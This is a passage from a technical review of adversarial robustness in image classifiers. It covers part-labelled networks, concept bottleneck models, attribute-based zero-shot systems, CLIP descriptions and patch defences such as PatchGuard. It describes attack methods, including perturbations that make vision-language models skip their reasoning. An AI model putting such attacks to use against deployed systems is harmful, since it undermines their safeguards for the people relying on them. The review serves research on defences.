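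Li and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of less than ±0.5 points for the average over the four attacks, so the 1.5-point gain in that average is unlikely to be due to the choice of test images. For a single attack, with 10,000 images and an accuracy of 39%, the interval is about ±1 point, which is as large as the gain at 4/255. Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise than this, but how much more depends on how often the networks disagree, which Li and colleagues do not report. They also do not report how much the results vary between training runs.

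A second experiment, on 200 ImageNet classes with a related network called ResNeXt-50, makes it more likely that the gain is real. Part labels raised robust accuracy from 48.0% to 48.9% at 4/255 and from 27.6% to 28.5% at 8/255, and clean accuracy from 67.9% to 69.0%.

However, part labels may just make the network slightly more accurate in general. They raised average accuracy on images with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects, from 34.9% to 36.4% with adversarial training and from 40.8% to 42.1% without it. These gains are about as large as the gains under attack, so there is little sign that parts help especially against an adversary.

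### Larger networks and more images

Other changes to adversarial training help more than part labels do. Even in the same study, better training settings put the baseline, which uses no part labels, 2.2 points above the best earlier robust ResNet-50 on average across the four attacks. Adding part labels then raised the average by another 1.5 points.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) made one change at a time to the training of a newer network, ConvNeXt-T, with a modified first layer. They started adversarial training from a good ordinary classifier instead of random weights, then distorted and mixed the training images more heavily, then trained for longer. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested larger networks and datasets. The table compares some of these gains with the gain from part labels, all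 at 4/255.

| Change | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part labels (Li and colleagues) | 38.1% | 39.1% | 1.0 |
| Better starting weights (Singh and colleagues) | 37.6% | 42.2% | 4.6 |
| Heavier distortion of training images (Singh and colleagues) | 42.2% | 47.5% | 5.3 |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 (Singh and colleagues) | 47.5% | 49.5% | 2.0 |
| Larger network (Wang and colleagues) | 53.0% | 55.0% | 2.0 |
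| About ten times as many images, same length of training (Wang and colleagues) | 55.0% | 56.1% | 1.1 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the networks differ and Wang and colleagues' figures come from 20-step PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Li and colleagues' baseline also started from a good ordinary classifier, so it already included one of these gains.

The last row is the most favourable comparison for part labels. For the same length of training, outlining parts in 100,000 images seems to help about as much as adding some 12 million images with ordinary labels. But larger datasets also make it worthwhile to train larger networks for longer. With a billion weights and more than a billion captioned images, Wang and colleagues reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier model and 62.12% for the top model on RobustBench. The training took about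 15 times as much computation as the earlier record.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) likewise found that model size mattered more than the amount of data. Across 36 vision models, a tenfold increase in model size reduced attack success rates by 13.4% on average, and a tenfold increase in data reduced them by 3.2%. However, these attacks were much milder and included random noise, masks and changes of style.

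A network only slightly larger than ResNet-50 can be much more robust. Reznik and colleagues list a version of ConvNeXt-T with 28.6 million weights at 50.1% under AutoAttack on their sample of 1,000 images. Replacing the network and its training recipe therefore adds about 11 points, while adding part labels adds one. A designer could try to combine the two, since MPM requires no extra computation to classify an image. But Li and colleagues tested only ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50, so it is unclear whether part labels would still add a point in a stronger network.

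### When part labels make a network less robust

Li and colleagues also trained several reduced versions of MPM, which show how sensitive the gain is to the design.

| Version | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No part labels | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% |
| Full MPM | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| Hand-drawn part labels only | 65.5% | 33.0% | 9.4% |
| Machine-made labels without the class filter | 67.8% | 38.8% | 13.1% |
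| Coarsest grid only | 67.3% | 36.9% | 8.8% |
| Two coarsest grids | 67.6% | 37.1% | 11.7% |
| Three grids without links between them | 67.4% | 36.9% | 11.7% |
| Outlines of whole objects instead of parts | 67.5% | 37.3% | not given |
| Two-stage classifier, 60.9 million weights | 67.3% | 38.7% | 13.0% |

Using only the hand-drawn labels lowered accuracy by five points at 4/255. Li and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to the 100,000 images with those labels. The machine-made labels are therefore needed, and their quality matters a little, since the class filter raised accuracy by 0.3 points at 4/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

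Li and colleagues conclude from the versions with fewer grids or no links that every element of the design contributes. But learning about parts did not reliably help, since a network that learned to find them on one or two grids was less robust than one that had never seen a part label. It is hard to see why parts would protect a classifier only when it learns them on three linked grids. Results may instead vary by a point or more between training runs, in which case the best of several designs will look better than it is. Repeating each run a few times would settle whether they do.

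The whole-object version is the most direct test of whether the division into parts matters. At 4/255 it scored 1.8 points less than MPM, which suggests that the division helps. But it also scored 0.8 points less than the network with no outlines, so some of the difference may come from a poor training run. Against ℓ2 attacks, the whole-object version scored 23.6%, a gain of 2.0 points compared with MPM's 2.7. Most of MPM's improvement against these attacks therefore seems to come from learning where the object is, as in Sitawarin and colleagues' experiments.

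In a smaller experiment on 200 classes, robust accuracy was about the same for every part-loss weight λ above zero, while clean accuracy rose with λ. Part labels had also mainly improved clean accuracy in Sitawarin and colleagues' PGD-trained models.

### Comparisons with earlier part-based classifiers

MPM looks much better than the earlier part-based classifiers when Li and colleagues compare them directly. For these tests, they trained MPM at 8/255 and let it choose only among the classes the earlier classifier had used.

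| Task | Classifier | Clean | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 classes | ROCK | 54.5% | 17.3% |
| 125 classes | MPM | 70.0% | 18.9% |
| 11 broad classes | Sitawarin and colleagues' classifier | 85.6% | 39.4% |
| 11 broad classes | MPM | 91.4% | 43.7% |

The training data explain at least some of the difference. The earlier classifiers could learn only from the roughly 20,000 images with part labels, whereas MPM learned from all of ImageNet, which has more than 60 times as many images. Doubling the number of photographs improved Sitawarin and colleagues' flat network by 4.2 points, almost exactly MPM's lead on the 11 broad classes. MPM also learned to distinguish 1,000 narrow classes, which may make the broad ones easier to separate.

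Li and colleagues warn that the results are not directly comparable for this reason. They do not include a flat ResNet-50 trained on the same ImageNet images and tested on the same classes, which would show how much of the lead comes from parts. The two-stage classifier that they trained on all of ImageNet is a fairer comparison, and MPM beat it by only 0.4 points at 4/255.

### Whether the finished model classifies by parts

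By the usual definition, MPM is a flat classifier once the branches are removed. It doesn't output parts, and nothing forces its label to agree with the parts in the image. Li and colleagues argue that its internal features still represent the parts implicitly. Each branch is so simple that it can compute little, so the shared layers must already contain most of the information needed to produce the part map.

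That argument shows that the information is available, but not that the classifier uses it. The last layer could predict "bird" from feather texture even though earlier layers have located the head and wings. An attacker could then change the label without disturbing the parts. The composition theorem gives no protection against this, because MPM does not compute its label from the extracted parts.

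MPM's results are easier to trust than ROCK's because MPM doesn't use parts at test time, so AutoAttack can follow its gradient from the label back to the pixels as it would for any other ResNet-50.

Any rich extra task might help as much as finding parts. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) added tasks that used no part labels, such as estimating depth and reconstructing the image, to a network that segments street scenes. With adversarial training at a budget of 4/255, the best combination raised the overlap between predicted and true regions under attack from 17.05% to 19.45%. But depth describes the physical layout of a scene, so the result does not mean that any extra label would work.

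Two experiments could separate these explanations. Li and colleagues could keep the branches after training and attack only the label. If the branches still found a bird's head and wings when the label had changed to "cat", the classifier would not be relying on those parts. They could also train a version on equally detailed outlines that do not follow real parts, such as arbitrary pieces of each object. If that version were just as robust, the benefit would come from the detail of the supervision rather than from learning real parts.

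## Attributes and verbal descriptions as the intermediate step

MPM can locate a bird's wings and still assign a label that doesn't depend on them. A concept bottleneck model prevents this by computing the label only from named features. These features can be attributes, such as "striped" or "has a hooked beak", as well as regions of the image. Annotators record attributes by ticking a list instead of drawing outlines.

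### From an image to attributes to a label

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues gave the design its name in 2020. A network f turns the image x into a score between 0 and 1 for each attribute, and a smaller model g turns the scores into a label. They tested it on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as beak shape and wing colour. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, write the training loss as

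L = L_Y(g(f(x)), y) + λ · L_C(f(x), c)

L_Y is the error on the correct label y, L_C is the error on the correct attributes c, and λ sets their relative weight.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages. In independent training, g learns from the annotators' attributes, so its training data doesn't include f's mistakes. In sequential training, f learns first and g then learns from f's scores. Joint training adjusts both at once to reduce the loss above. On CUB, accuracy was about 80% with joint training and about 76% with the other two, compared with 82% to 83% for an ordinary network.

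The second stage is often just a weighted sum for each label, which makes it easy to work out what an attacker has to change. Suppose a model has three attributes and two labels:

hawk = 3 · (hooked beak) + 1 · (striped wings)

crane = 3 · (long legs)

A model gives a photograph of a hawk 0.9 for "hooked beak", 0.4 for "striped wings" and 0.3 for "long legs", so hawk beats crane by 3.1 to 0.9. An attacker who can change only one attribute could lower "hooked beak" from 0.9 to just under 0.17, which brings the hawk's total below the crane's. An attacker who can change two attributes can make a smaller change to each. If "hooked beak" falls to 0.53 and "long legs" rises to 0.67, crane wins by 2.01 to 1.99, although the model still gives "hooked beak" a probability above 0.5.

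Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, gives a formula for the smallest change that makes a wrong label t catch up with the correct label y:

δ = m · (w_t − w_y) / ‖w_t − w_y‖²

Here m is the correct label's lead, and w_t and w_y are the two labels' weights. The length of this change is m / ‖w_t − w_y‖. In the example, the lead is 2.2 and the weights differ by (−3, −1, 3), which has length √19, so the scores have to move a distance of 2.2 / √19, or about 0.50.

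A real attacker can change only pixels, so how hard the attack is depends on how easily a perturbation changes the attribute scores. Both stages have usable gradients, and PGD can follow them from the label back to the image. By the composition theorem, robust attribute scores would give a robust label, but nothing in the training described above makes the scores robust.

### Extra information in the scores

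The scores can also carry information unrelated to the attributes they are named after, a problem known as leakage. Suppose two species of gull both have hooked beaks. A jointly trained model might learn to give one species 0.71 for "hooked beak" and the other 0.78, so that g can distinguish them by a difference unrelated to their beaks. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues identified the problem in 2021 and found that joint training caused leakage even when they forced the attributes to be uncorrelated.

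Leakage weakens the case for using attributes as a defence. A person would read an attribute score of either 0.71 or 0.78 as "yes", so a perturbation that changes the label by moving the score from one to the other has not changed any attribute in the ordinary sense. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would prevent this, but only an adaptive attack could show whether the rounding helped.

Some remedies for leakage create another route for attack. Sinha and Zhang describe models with a side channel, which passes information from the image straight to the label so that the attribute scores don't have to carry it. The scores may then represent the named attributes more faithfully, but an attacker can change the label through the side channel without changing the scores.

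Attribute scores may not depend on the part of the image that shows the attribute. Sinha and Zhang review a 2024 study by Naveen Raman and colleagues, who covered up the region that showed an attribute and found that bottleneck models still gave the attribute a score. Earlier work with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an output, had found that attribute scores also responded to the background. If the score for "hooked beak" partly depends on the bird's general appearance or surroundings, an attacker can change it without altering the beak, and the altered pixels may also affect many other attribute scores.

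### Attacks on the explanation and attacks on the label

Sanchit Sinha and colleagues published the first study of input attacks on bottleneck models in 2023. They perturbed images to remove an attribute, introduce one, or do both across a set of attributes, while trying to keep the label the same. In a medical system, such an attack could leave a correct diagnosis next to a false list of symptoms. This could mislead anyone who relies on the attributes as an explanation, but it does not reduce robust accuracy, which depends only on the labels.

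In 2024, Bader Rasheed and colleagues found that bottleneck models, especially sequentially trained ones, predicted labels more accurately than end-to-end networks under weak to moderate attacks. They suggested that the bottleneck filters out detail irrelevant to the label. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, point out that this result does not contradict the 2023 study, because that study measured attributes rather than labels. However, an advantage that appears only under weak to moderate attacks is poor evidence of robustness, because gradient masking can produce the same pattern.

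*Birds look like cars*, a 2025 study of interpretable networks, describes another attack, in which someone with access to the model tampers with the example features that a different type of network learns for itself. The study argues that this attack cannot work on a standard bottleneck model, because training ties each score to a labelled attribute. The labels therefore give some protection against changes to what the scores mean, but they do not stop an attacker from perturbing the image.

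### Bottleneck and ordinary models compared

Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of bottleneck and ordinary classifiers. Both used the same ResNet-50, but the bottleneck version predicted attributes from the finished network's features and derived the label from those attributes. The two classifiers therefore shared nearly all their layers, which limits how different their weaknesses could be.

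Zhang and colleagues changed the input to an image generator rather than the pixels of an image. The generator starts from a list of random numbers, called a latent code, and has an internal layer that represents attributes. A small change to the code alters the image smoothly, while switching an attribute from "present" to "absent" produces a different bird. Zhang and colleagues used only generated images on which both classifiers initially agreed, then counted how often each classifier's label changed.

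On bird images with 15 attributes, the bottleneck model was slightly less stable under random changes than the ordinary network. A small change to the code changed its label on 46.6% of images, compared with 42.2% for the ordinary network. When Zhang and colleagues switched five attributes, the figures were 80.1% and 77.7%. After they corrected for nine comparisons, only the difference with five attributes switched was statistically significant. On RIVAL-10, a set of ten easily distinguished classes such as cars and cats, both models hardly ever changed their label unless many attributes changed.

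They then replaced the random changes with a version of PGD that ran through the whole system, including the generator. The table shows the share of bird images for which each classifier's label did not change.

| What the attacker changes | Attack size | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Generator's attributes | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
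| Generator's attributes | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck shifts a classifier's sensitivity from one kind of change to another rather than reducing it for every kind. They suggest that the bottleneck filters out some smooth changes but gives attackers a new target in the attributes. The second suggestion is doubtful because the attack altered the attributes inside the generator, which both classifiers share, and not those in the bottleneck. Changing an attribute may also make the picture show a different species, in which case a new label could be correct.

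They also recommend bottlenecks for tasks with similar classes, but the evidence for this is weak. When they added ten classes that resembled the original RIVAL-10 ones, the bottleneck changed its label on 6.1% of images after a moderate change to the code, compared with 8.0% for ResNet-50. When they repeated the test with DenseNet-161, another standard network, the bottleneck version changed its label more often than the ordinary one, on 10.0% of images compared with 6.7%. The bottleneck had also been slightly less stable under random changes on the 200 bird species, which are very similar to one another.

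The number of attributes in the vocabulary made no consistent difference either. On RIVAL-10, with ten attributes switched, the bottleneck was slightly more stable than the ordinary network when the vocabulary had 27 attributes and slightly less stable when it had 36. Zhang and colleagues say that none of these tests replaces an attack on the pixels, so the tests cannot provide a robust accuracy at 8/255 to compare with those of the part-based classifiers.

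### Widening the gap between labels

If a small change in the attribute scores is enough to change the label, a designer could try to train the second stage so that a larger change is needed. Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training loss:

L_stability = −log(1 + ‖δ‖²)

Here δ is the smallest change in the scores that produces a wrong label, as in the hawk example. A larger δ makes the loss smaller, so training pushes the labels apart. Sridhar tested the method on 15 bird species with 312 attributes, using a ResNet-18. The table shows the results as the weight on this loss term increases.

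| Weight on the stability term | Clean accuracy | Size of the change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.3 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,250 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36.8 million |

Sridhar's abstract combines results from two different models when it reports that the defence raised the required change from 0.46 to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the original. The model that reached 4,250 lost 10.6 points of accuracy. At Sridhar's recommended setting of 0.083, the model lost only 2 points, and the required change rose to 14.3.

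The larger numbers cannot be distances to the nearest wrong label, so they do not measure how hard the model is to attack. Each of the 312 attribute scores lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If an image needed a change of 4,250 to get another label, no possible set of scores could give it one, and the model would have to choose the same label for every image. Such a model could not be 61.6% accurate on 15 species. Even the figure of 14.3 is implausibly close to the limit.

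Sridhar also argues that protecting the scores protects the pixels. If a perturbation of ℓ2 size r can move the scores by at most L · r, then moving the scores by ‖δ‖ requires a perturbation of at least

‖δ‖ / L

The inequality is correct, but the protection it guarantees depends on L, the sensitivity of the attribute network. With L = 100, for example, a perturbation of only 0.005 might be enough to move the scores by 0.5. SPECTRA does not directly lower L, because its extra term acts on the step from attributes to labels and uses the annotators' attributes instead of perturbed images. In two illustrated examples, attacks on the pixels changed the baseline's label but not the defended model's. A proper test would run PGD from the label to the pixels on the whole test set and include an adversarially trained baseline.

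### Recognising classes from a list of attributes

Attributes also allow a classifier to recognise classes it has never seen. In zero-shot learning, an expert describes each class by a list of attributes, so that a zebra, for instance, is horse-like and striped. The network learns to predict attributes from pictures of other animals, and at test time the system chooses the class whose list is most similar to the prediction:

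ŷ = argmax over y of cos(ŝ, s_y)

Here ŝ is the predicted list, s_y is the expert's list for class y, and the cosine measures how closely their directions match. The system resembles an error-correcting code with dozens or hundreds of outputs, so one might expect it to tolerate several wrong attributes.

*Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (Peng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested three recent systems with different types of network on AWA2 (50 kinds of animal, 85 attributes), CUB (312 attributes) and SUN (717 kinds of scene, 102 attributes). Accuracy on unseen classes ranged from 63.1% to 79.4% without an attack. One step of PGD reduced it by less than four points, but five steps reduced it to between 0.0% and 0.1% for every system on every dataset. Having hundreds of attributes gave no visible protection, which fits the experiments with error-correcting codes, where an attacker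 could flip many outputs of a shared network at once. The paper gives attack strength as a number of steps, so its results are not directly comparable with those at a fixed budget such as 8/255.

The attack looked less complete when the systems could also choose classes from their training data. They tend to favour these familiar classes, so designers subtract a constant from each one's score. On AWA2, five steps of PGD reduced one system's accuracy on familiar animals from 84.8% to 0.0%, but its accuracy on unseen animals was 37.5% after the attack. When Peng and colleagues chose a new constant after the attack, accuracy rose to 35.9% on familiar animals and was 31.5% on unseen ones.

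They call the original attack's success spurious for this reason. A defender could not easily exploit the recovery, however, because finding the best new constant requires the correct labels of the attacked images. They also designed an attack that increases the difference between the average scores of familiar and unseen classes. After five steps of this attack, the same system's accuracy was 3.2% on familiar animals and 5.9% on unseen ones, even with the best constant.

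Peng and colleagues also attacked the attributes directly. On the unseen animals in AWA2, ten attack steps raised one system's mean squared error on the attributes from 0.016 to 0.044. When they required the label to stay the same, the error rose only to 0.022. This requirement restricts the attack because the system computes the label from the attributes. The attributes can still become noticeably less accurate without changing the label, so a correct label doesn't guarantee accurate attributes.

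### Attacking a rule instead of a label

The connection between attributes and labels can itself be a target. *Attack logics, not outputs* proposed in 2025 that testers should look for images on which a network breaks a rule such as

red and octagonal ⇒ stop sign

The method works on an ordinary network that has already finished training. A tester attaches a simple linear detector for each attribute to one of the hidden layers and trains only the detectors. Fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be partly true, then turns the rule into a number that PGD can follow. One common version measures how badly the network breaks the rule as

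min( red, octagonal, 1 − stop sign )

If the network gives 0.9 for "red", 0.8 for "octagonal" and 0.1 for "stop sign", the violation is 0.8. The attack perturbs the image to maximize the violation.

*Attack logics, not outputs* proves that the outputs that break a rule such as "anything red and octagonal is a stop sign" are never more numerous than those an ordinary attack accepts. An ordinary attack only has to turn off "stop sign", while a rule-breaking attack must also keep "red" and "octagonal" on. The 2025 paper suggested that the resulting images might therefore be especially useful for retraining. But the narrower search is a disadvantage for security, because a perturbation that turns off both "octagonal" and "stop sign" gives the wrong label without breaking the rule, so a network could pass the rule-based test and still be easy to fool. The opposite kind of rule, that anything without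 eight sides is not a stop sign, catches images that the network still labels "stop sign" although it no longer detects an octagon.

A later, longer version of *Attack logics, not outputs* tested retraining on handwritten digits and German road signs, using rules such as "a stop sign is octagonal and red and has the word STOP". It trained five types of network on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images. As a control, it trained some networks on images whose perturbations had the opposite aim of making the network obey the rules more closely. The table gives the results on road-sign images perturbed by ordinary PGD. F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1, combining the share of signs of each class that the network finds with the share of its labels that are right.

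| Network | No retraining | Retrained on PGD images | Retrained on rule-breaking images | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.057 | 0.906 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| M3 | 0.114 | 0.935 | 0.788 | 0.849 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.003 | 0.667 | 0.664 | 0.609 |
| VGG-16 | 0.000 | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.909 |
| Vision transformer | 0.000 | 0.866 | 0.689 | 0.637 |

Retraining on rule-breaking images helped a great deal, but retraining on ordinary PGD images helped more in every row, and the same was true for handwritten digits. The control did better than the rule-breaking images on M3 and almost as well elsewhere. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on perturbed images of any kind rather than from the content of the rules.

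These scores are also weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. The PGD images appear to come from attacks on the original networks, so the retrained networks were not tested on perturbations designed for them. The budget was 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255, so it is surprising that several scores are above 0.9. A fairer test would attack each retrained network directly.

The rules may be more useful against shortcuts, which are accidental clues that predict the label in the training data. In a separate test, each type of sign had its own small coloured rectangle in the training images, so a network could learn to classify by the rectangle instead of the sign. The vision transformer's F1 on the original images was only 0.132. Retraining raised this to 0.926 with PGD images and to 0.939 with rule-breaking images. For ResNet-8, the figures were 0.861 and 0.881, but its results varied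 by four or five points between runs. PGD images removed most of the dependence on the shortcut, and the rules added one or two points.

### Descriptions in words

Attribute lists take experts a long time to write, but a language model can describe any class in seconds. In 2022 Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick prompted the language model GPT-3 to list the visible features that distinguish each class. For a hen, it might list two legs, feathers and a red comb. CLIP then scored how well the image matched each description, and the method chose the class with the highest average score. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by about three to five percentage points over using class names alone, with no further training.

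The descriptions look like separate feature detectors, but a little algebra shows that they are not. CLIP turns the image into one list of numbers, v, and each description into another, eᵢ. The match between them is the product eᵢ · v, so the average over n descriptions is

(1/n) · Σ over i of (eᵢ · v) = ē · v

where ē is the average of the eᵢ. The system therefore behaves exactly like a flat classifier that compares the image with one fixed direction per class. An attacker doesn't have to defeat "two legs" and "feathers" separately, because changing v changes every match at once. The descriptions also leave CLIP's easily fooled image network exactly as it was.

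It is also unclear how much the descriptions' meaning contributes to clean accuracy. In 2023, Karsten Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of characters and got similar average accuracy across a range of datasets. Some of the benefit apparently comes from averaging over many phrases, regardless of their meaning. If random phrases work about as well, the predicted label probably depends little on whether the image shows a described attribute, such as a bird's red comb.

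Models that reason step by step come closer to the original idea. A vision-language model can first describe the image, for example as a red sign with eight sides, and then infer the answer from that description. It doesn't combine its observations through a fixed average, so it might detect that two of them conflict. But the description still depends on an image network, and a perturbation can distort that network's output before the reasoning begins, so the model may reason correctly from a false description.

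Zefeng Wang and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning in 2024 by attacking open vision-language models as they answered multiple-choice questions about images. Reasoning before answering made the models only slightly more robust to existing attacks. The researchers then designed a perturbation that made the models skip the reasoning and answer immediately, which removed most of that improvement. The reasoning is an output of the network, so an attacker with access to the gradients can target it like any other output.

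Stronger reasoning models have given more encouraging results, but under weaker attacks. In January 2025, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the company's o1 models resisted several types of attack better when they spent more computation on reasoning. One test used adversarial images, but these had been designed to fool other models. Later in 2025, Tavish McDonald and colleagues studied open vision-language models whose gradients the attacker could use. Extra reasoning added little robustness to a model with an ordinary image network, but considerably more when the image network had been trained to resist perturbations.

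## Parts learned without part labels, and attacks confined to a patch

Outlines, attribute lists and written descriptions start from features that people have named. A network can also learn parts from images that have only class labels, as constellation models did by 2003. This saves thousands of hours of annotation, but the network may learn parts that no person would recognise. Researchers have attacked two such designs, compositional networks and capsule networks, with very different results.

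### A dictionary of parts and a map for each class

In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) set out to recognise partly hidden objects, such as a car behind a lamp post. They kept the convolutional layers of VGG-16, a standard network, and replaced the final layers that choose the label. The convolutional layers turn an image into a grid of cells and describe each cell with a list of numbers, called a feature vector, which is scaled to unit length.

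A clustering algorithm sorts the feature vectors from all the training images into groups, and the centre of each group becomes an entry in a dictionary. Image regions that match the same entry tend to look alike, and often they show the same thing, such as a tyre. The match between a feature vector f and entry k is

exp(σ · μₖ · f) / Z

where μₖ is the centre of the group, σ sets how quickly the match falls off, and Z is a constant. For each class, the network also learns how often each entry occurs in each cell. Tyres, for example, belong near the bottom of a car. Because a car looks different from the front and from the side, every class has several of these maps, one for each typical viewpoint, and the network uses the one that fits best.

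An outlier model deals with covered regions. It uses the same dictionary but has no map of positions, and it learns from photographs that contain none of the objects. Let Eₚ be how well the class's map explains cell p, and Oₚ how well the outlier model does. On a logarithmic scale, the score of a class is

Σ over p of max( log Eₚ, log Oₚ )

Suppose an image of a car has 100 cells. In each cell, log E is 2 for "car" and 1 for "van", and log O is 0, so the car wins by 200 to 100. An attacker covers ten cells with a pattern that scores −15 per cell for "car" and still scores 1 for "van". Without the outlier model, the car's score falls to 180 − 150 = 30, and the van wins with 100. With the outlier model, each covered cell adds 0 to the car's score instead of −15, and the car still wins by 180 to 100.

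The outlier model limits how much a covered cell can count against the right class. Scaling the vectors limits how much the cell can count in favour of a wrong class, because the match can't exceed exp(σ)/Z however extreme the pixels are.

### Patches against compositional networks

In *Robustness Out of the Box*, Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network built to recognise objects partly hidden by things such as lamp posts could also withstand adversarial patches. They used two black-box attacks, which query the classifier but have no access to its weights or gradients. One cuts patches from a collection of textures and uses reinforcement learning to choose the texture and position. The other, Sparse-RS, randomly changes the patch's position and pixels for up to 10,000 steps, keeping the changes that improve the attack.

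The first test used PASCAL3D+, which contains photographs of rigid objects such as cars and aeroplanes. The attack patches covered up to 10% of each image. Cosgrove and colleagues report the share of correctly classified images that each attack caused the model to misclassify. The table shows robust accuracy, calculated from these shares.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | One textured patch | Four textured patches | Sparse-RS, one patch |
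|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.8% | 8.3% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| VGG-16 trained on patched images | 96.0% | 63.2% | 19.7% | 23.6% |
| Compositional network | 98.2% | 90.5% | 73.7% | 80.5% |

These gains over adversarial training are among the largest for any part-based design, and clean accuracy barely drops. The four patches together cover the same area as the single patch. The comparison somewhat favours the compositional network, because the adversarially trained network was trained on a weaker patch attack than those in the test. Cosgrove and colleagues considered training on the stronger attacks too slow to be practical.

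German road signs were harder. The patches covered only 1% of the image, since the signs differ in small details.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | One textured patch | Sparse-RS, one patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.2% | 9.4% | 7.0% |
| VGG-16 trained on patched images | 95.5% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| Compositional network | 61.7% | 47.1% | 34.6% |
| With more class-specific parts | 75.9% | 45.1% | 27.2% |
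| The same, behind VGG-16, threshold 0.99 | 85.1% | 54.1% | 28.9% |
| The same, behind VGG-16, threshold 0.95 | 93.0% | 33.1% | 22.5% |

The basic compositional network confused speed-limit signs, which differ only in their digits. Cosgrove and colleagues raised its clean accuracy by training the features so that a single cell could predict the class, which gave "30" and "70" their own dictionary entries. They then ran an ordinary VGG-16 first and used the compositional network only when VGG-16's confidence fell below a threshold. This restored most of the clean accuracy, but an attack that makes VGG-16 confidently wrong bypasses the compositional network. At the 0.95 threshold, the combined system's lead over adversarial training under Sparse-RS shrank to about three points.

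This design cannot fix some of the failures. A patch over the digits of a speed-limit sign hides the only part that identifies the sign. In several such cases, the network detected the patch but still misclassified the sign.

Neither attack used gradients, which is the larger gap in the evidence. The compositional network is differentiable from end to end, so an adaptive attacker could use its gradient to find a pattern that fits a wrong class's map in exactly the right place. It is also hard to say how many cells a patch can affect. VGG-16's cells at this depth are 16 pixels apart, but each depends on a region 100 pixels wide. On a 224-by-224-pixel road-sign image, a patch 22 pixels wide can therefore influence up to 64 of the 196 cells, far more than it covers.

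### Counting the votes that a patch can reach

A network whose cells depend on much smaller regions makes a proof possible. Brendel and Bethge (2019) had already built one to make classifications easier to explain, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3-by-3 filters reduced to 1-by-1, so that each feature depends on a window only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network scores every class in every window and averages the scores, ignoring where the windows are. The right label was among its top five guesses for 80.5% of ImageNet images with 17-pixel windows and 87.6% with 33-pixel windows.

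Suppose each window casts one vote. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, read through 17-pixel windows placed 8 pixels apart, has 26 positions in each direction and 676 votes in all. If a patch is p pixels wide, the windows are r pixels wide and they are s pixels apart, then the patch touches at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

windows in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a patch 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the image, this is (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6, so the patch reaches at most 36 votes. Each of these can move from the winner to the runner-up, which changes the lead by two. A lead of more than 72 votes is therefore safe. If "car" beats "van" by 376 to 300, for example, the worst possible patch leaves it ahead by 340 to 336. The patch's contents don't matter, and neither does the attacker's knowledge of the network.

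BagNet doesn't have this protection, because it averages scores with no upper limit. One window with an enormous score for "van" could outweigh the other 675. Two earlier defences fixed this, one by squeezing every score into a fixed range and the other by counting votes. Both certified an image only if the lead was more than twice the number of features the patch could affect.

That rule is stricter than it needs to be, because a patch can reach only neighbouring windows. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, give an example with eleven votes in a row:

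C C W C C W C C W C C

C is a vote for the correct label and W is a vote for a wrong one. The correct label leads by 8 votes to 3. A patch that reaches three neighbouring votes can change at most two of them from correct to wrong, because one is always wrong already, so the correct label still wins by 6 to 5. Changing three correct votes would shift the lead by six, which is enough to reverse it.

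PatchGuard uses this by deleting the most suspicious block of windows. For each class, it finds the block, 6 by 6 in the example above, with the most evidence for that class and removes it. Negative evidence counts as zero. Let t be a wrong class's evidence in the windows that the patch can't reach, and e the evidence that the attacker creates for it in the others. The block that PatchGuard removes has the most evidence of any, so it holds at least e, and what remains is at most

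t + e − e = t

The attacker therefore can't raise a wrong class's score above what it already was outside the patch. They can still remove the right class's evidence under the patch, and PatchGuard then deletes another block of that evidence by mistake. If the right class's remaining score still exceeds every wrong class's t, wherever the patch goes, PatchGuard is certain to give the right label.

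### Certified accuracy against patches

The table shows results for PatchGuard with 17-pixel BagNet windows. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that PatchGuard classifies correctly and would provably still classify correctly with any single square patch of the stated size placed anywhere in the image.

| Dataset | Patch, share of image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
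| Ten easy ImageNet classes | 1% | 95.2% | 89.0% |
| Ten easy ImageNet classes | 3% | 94.8% | 83.0% |
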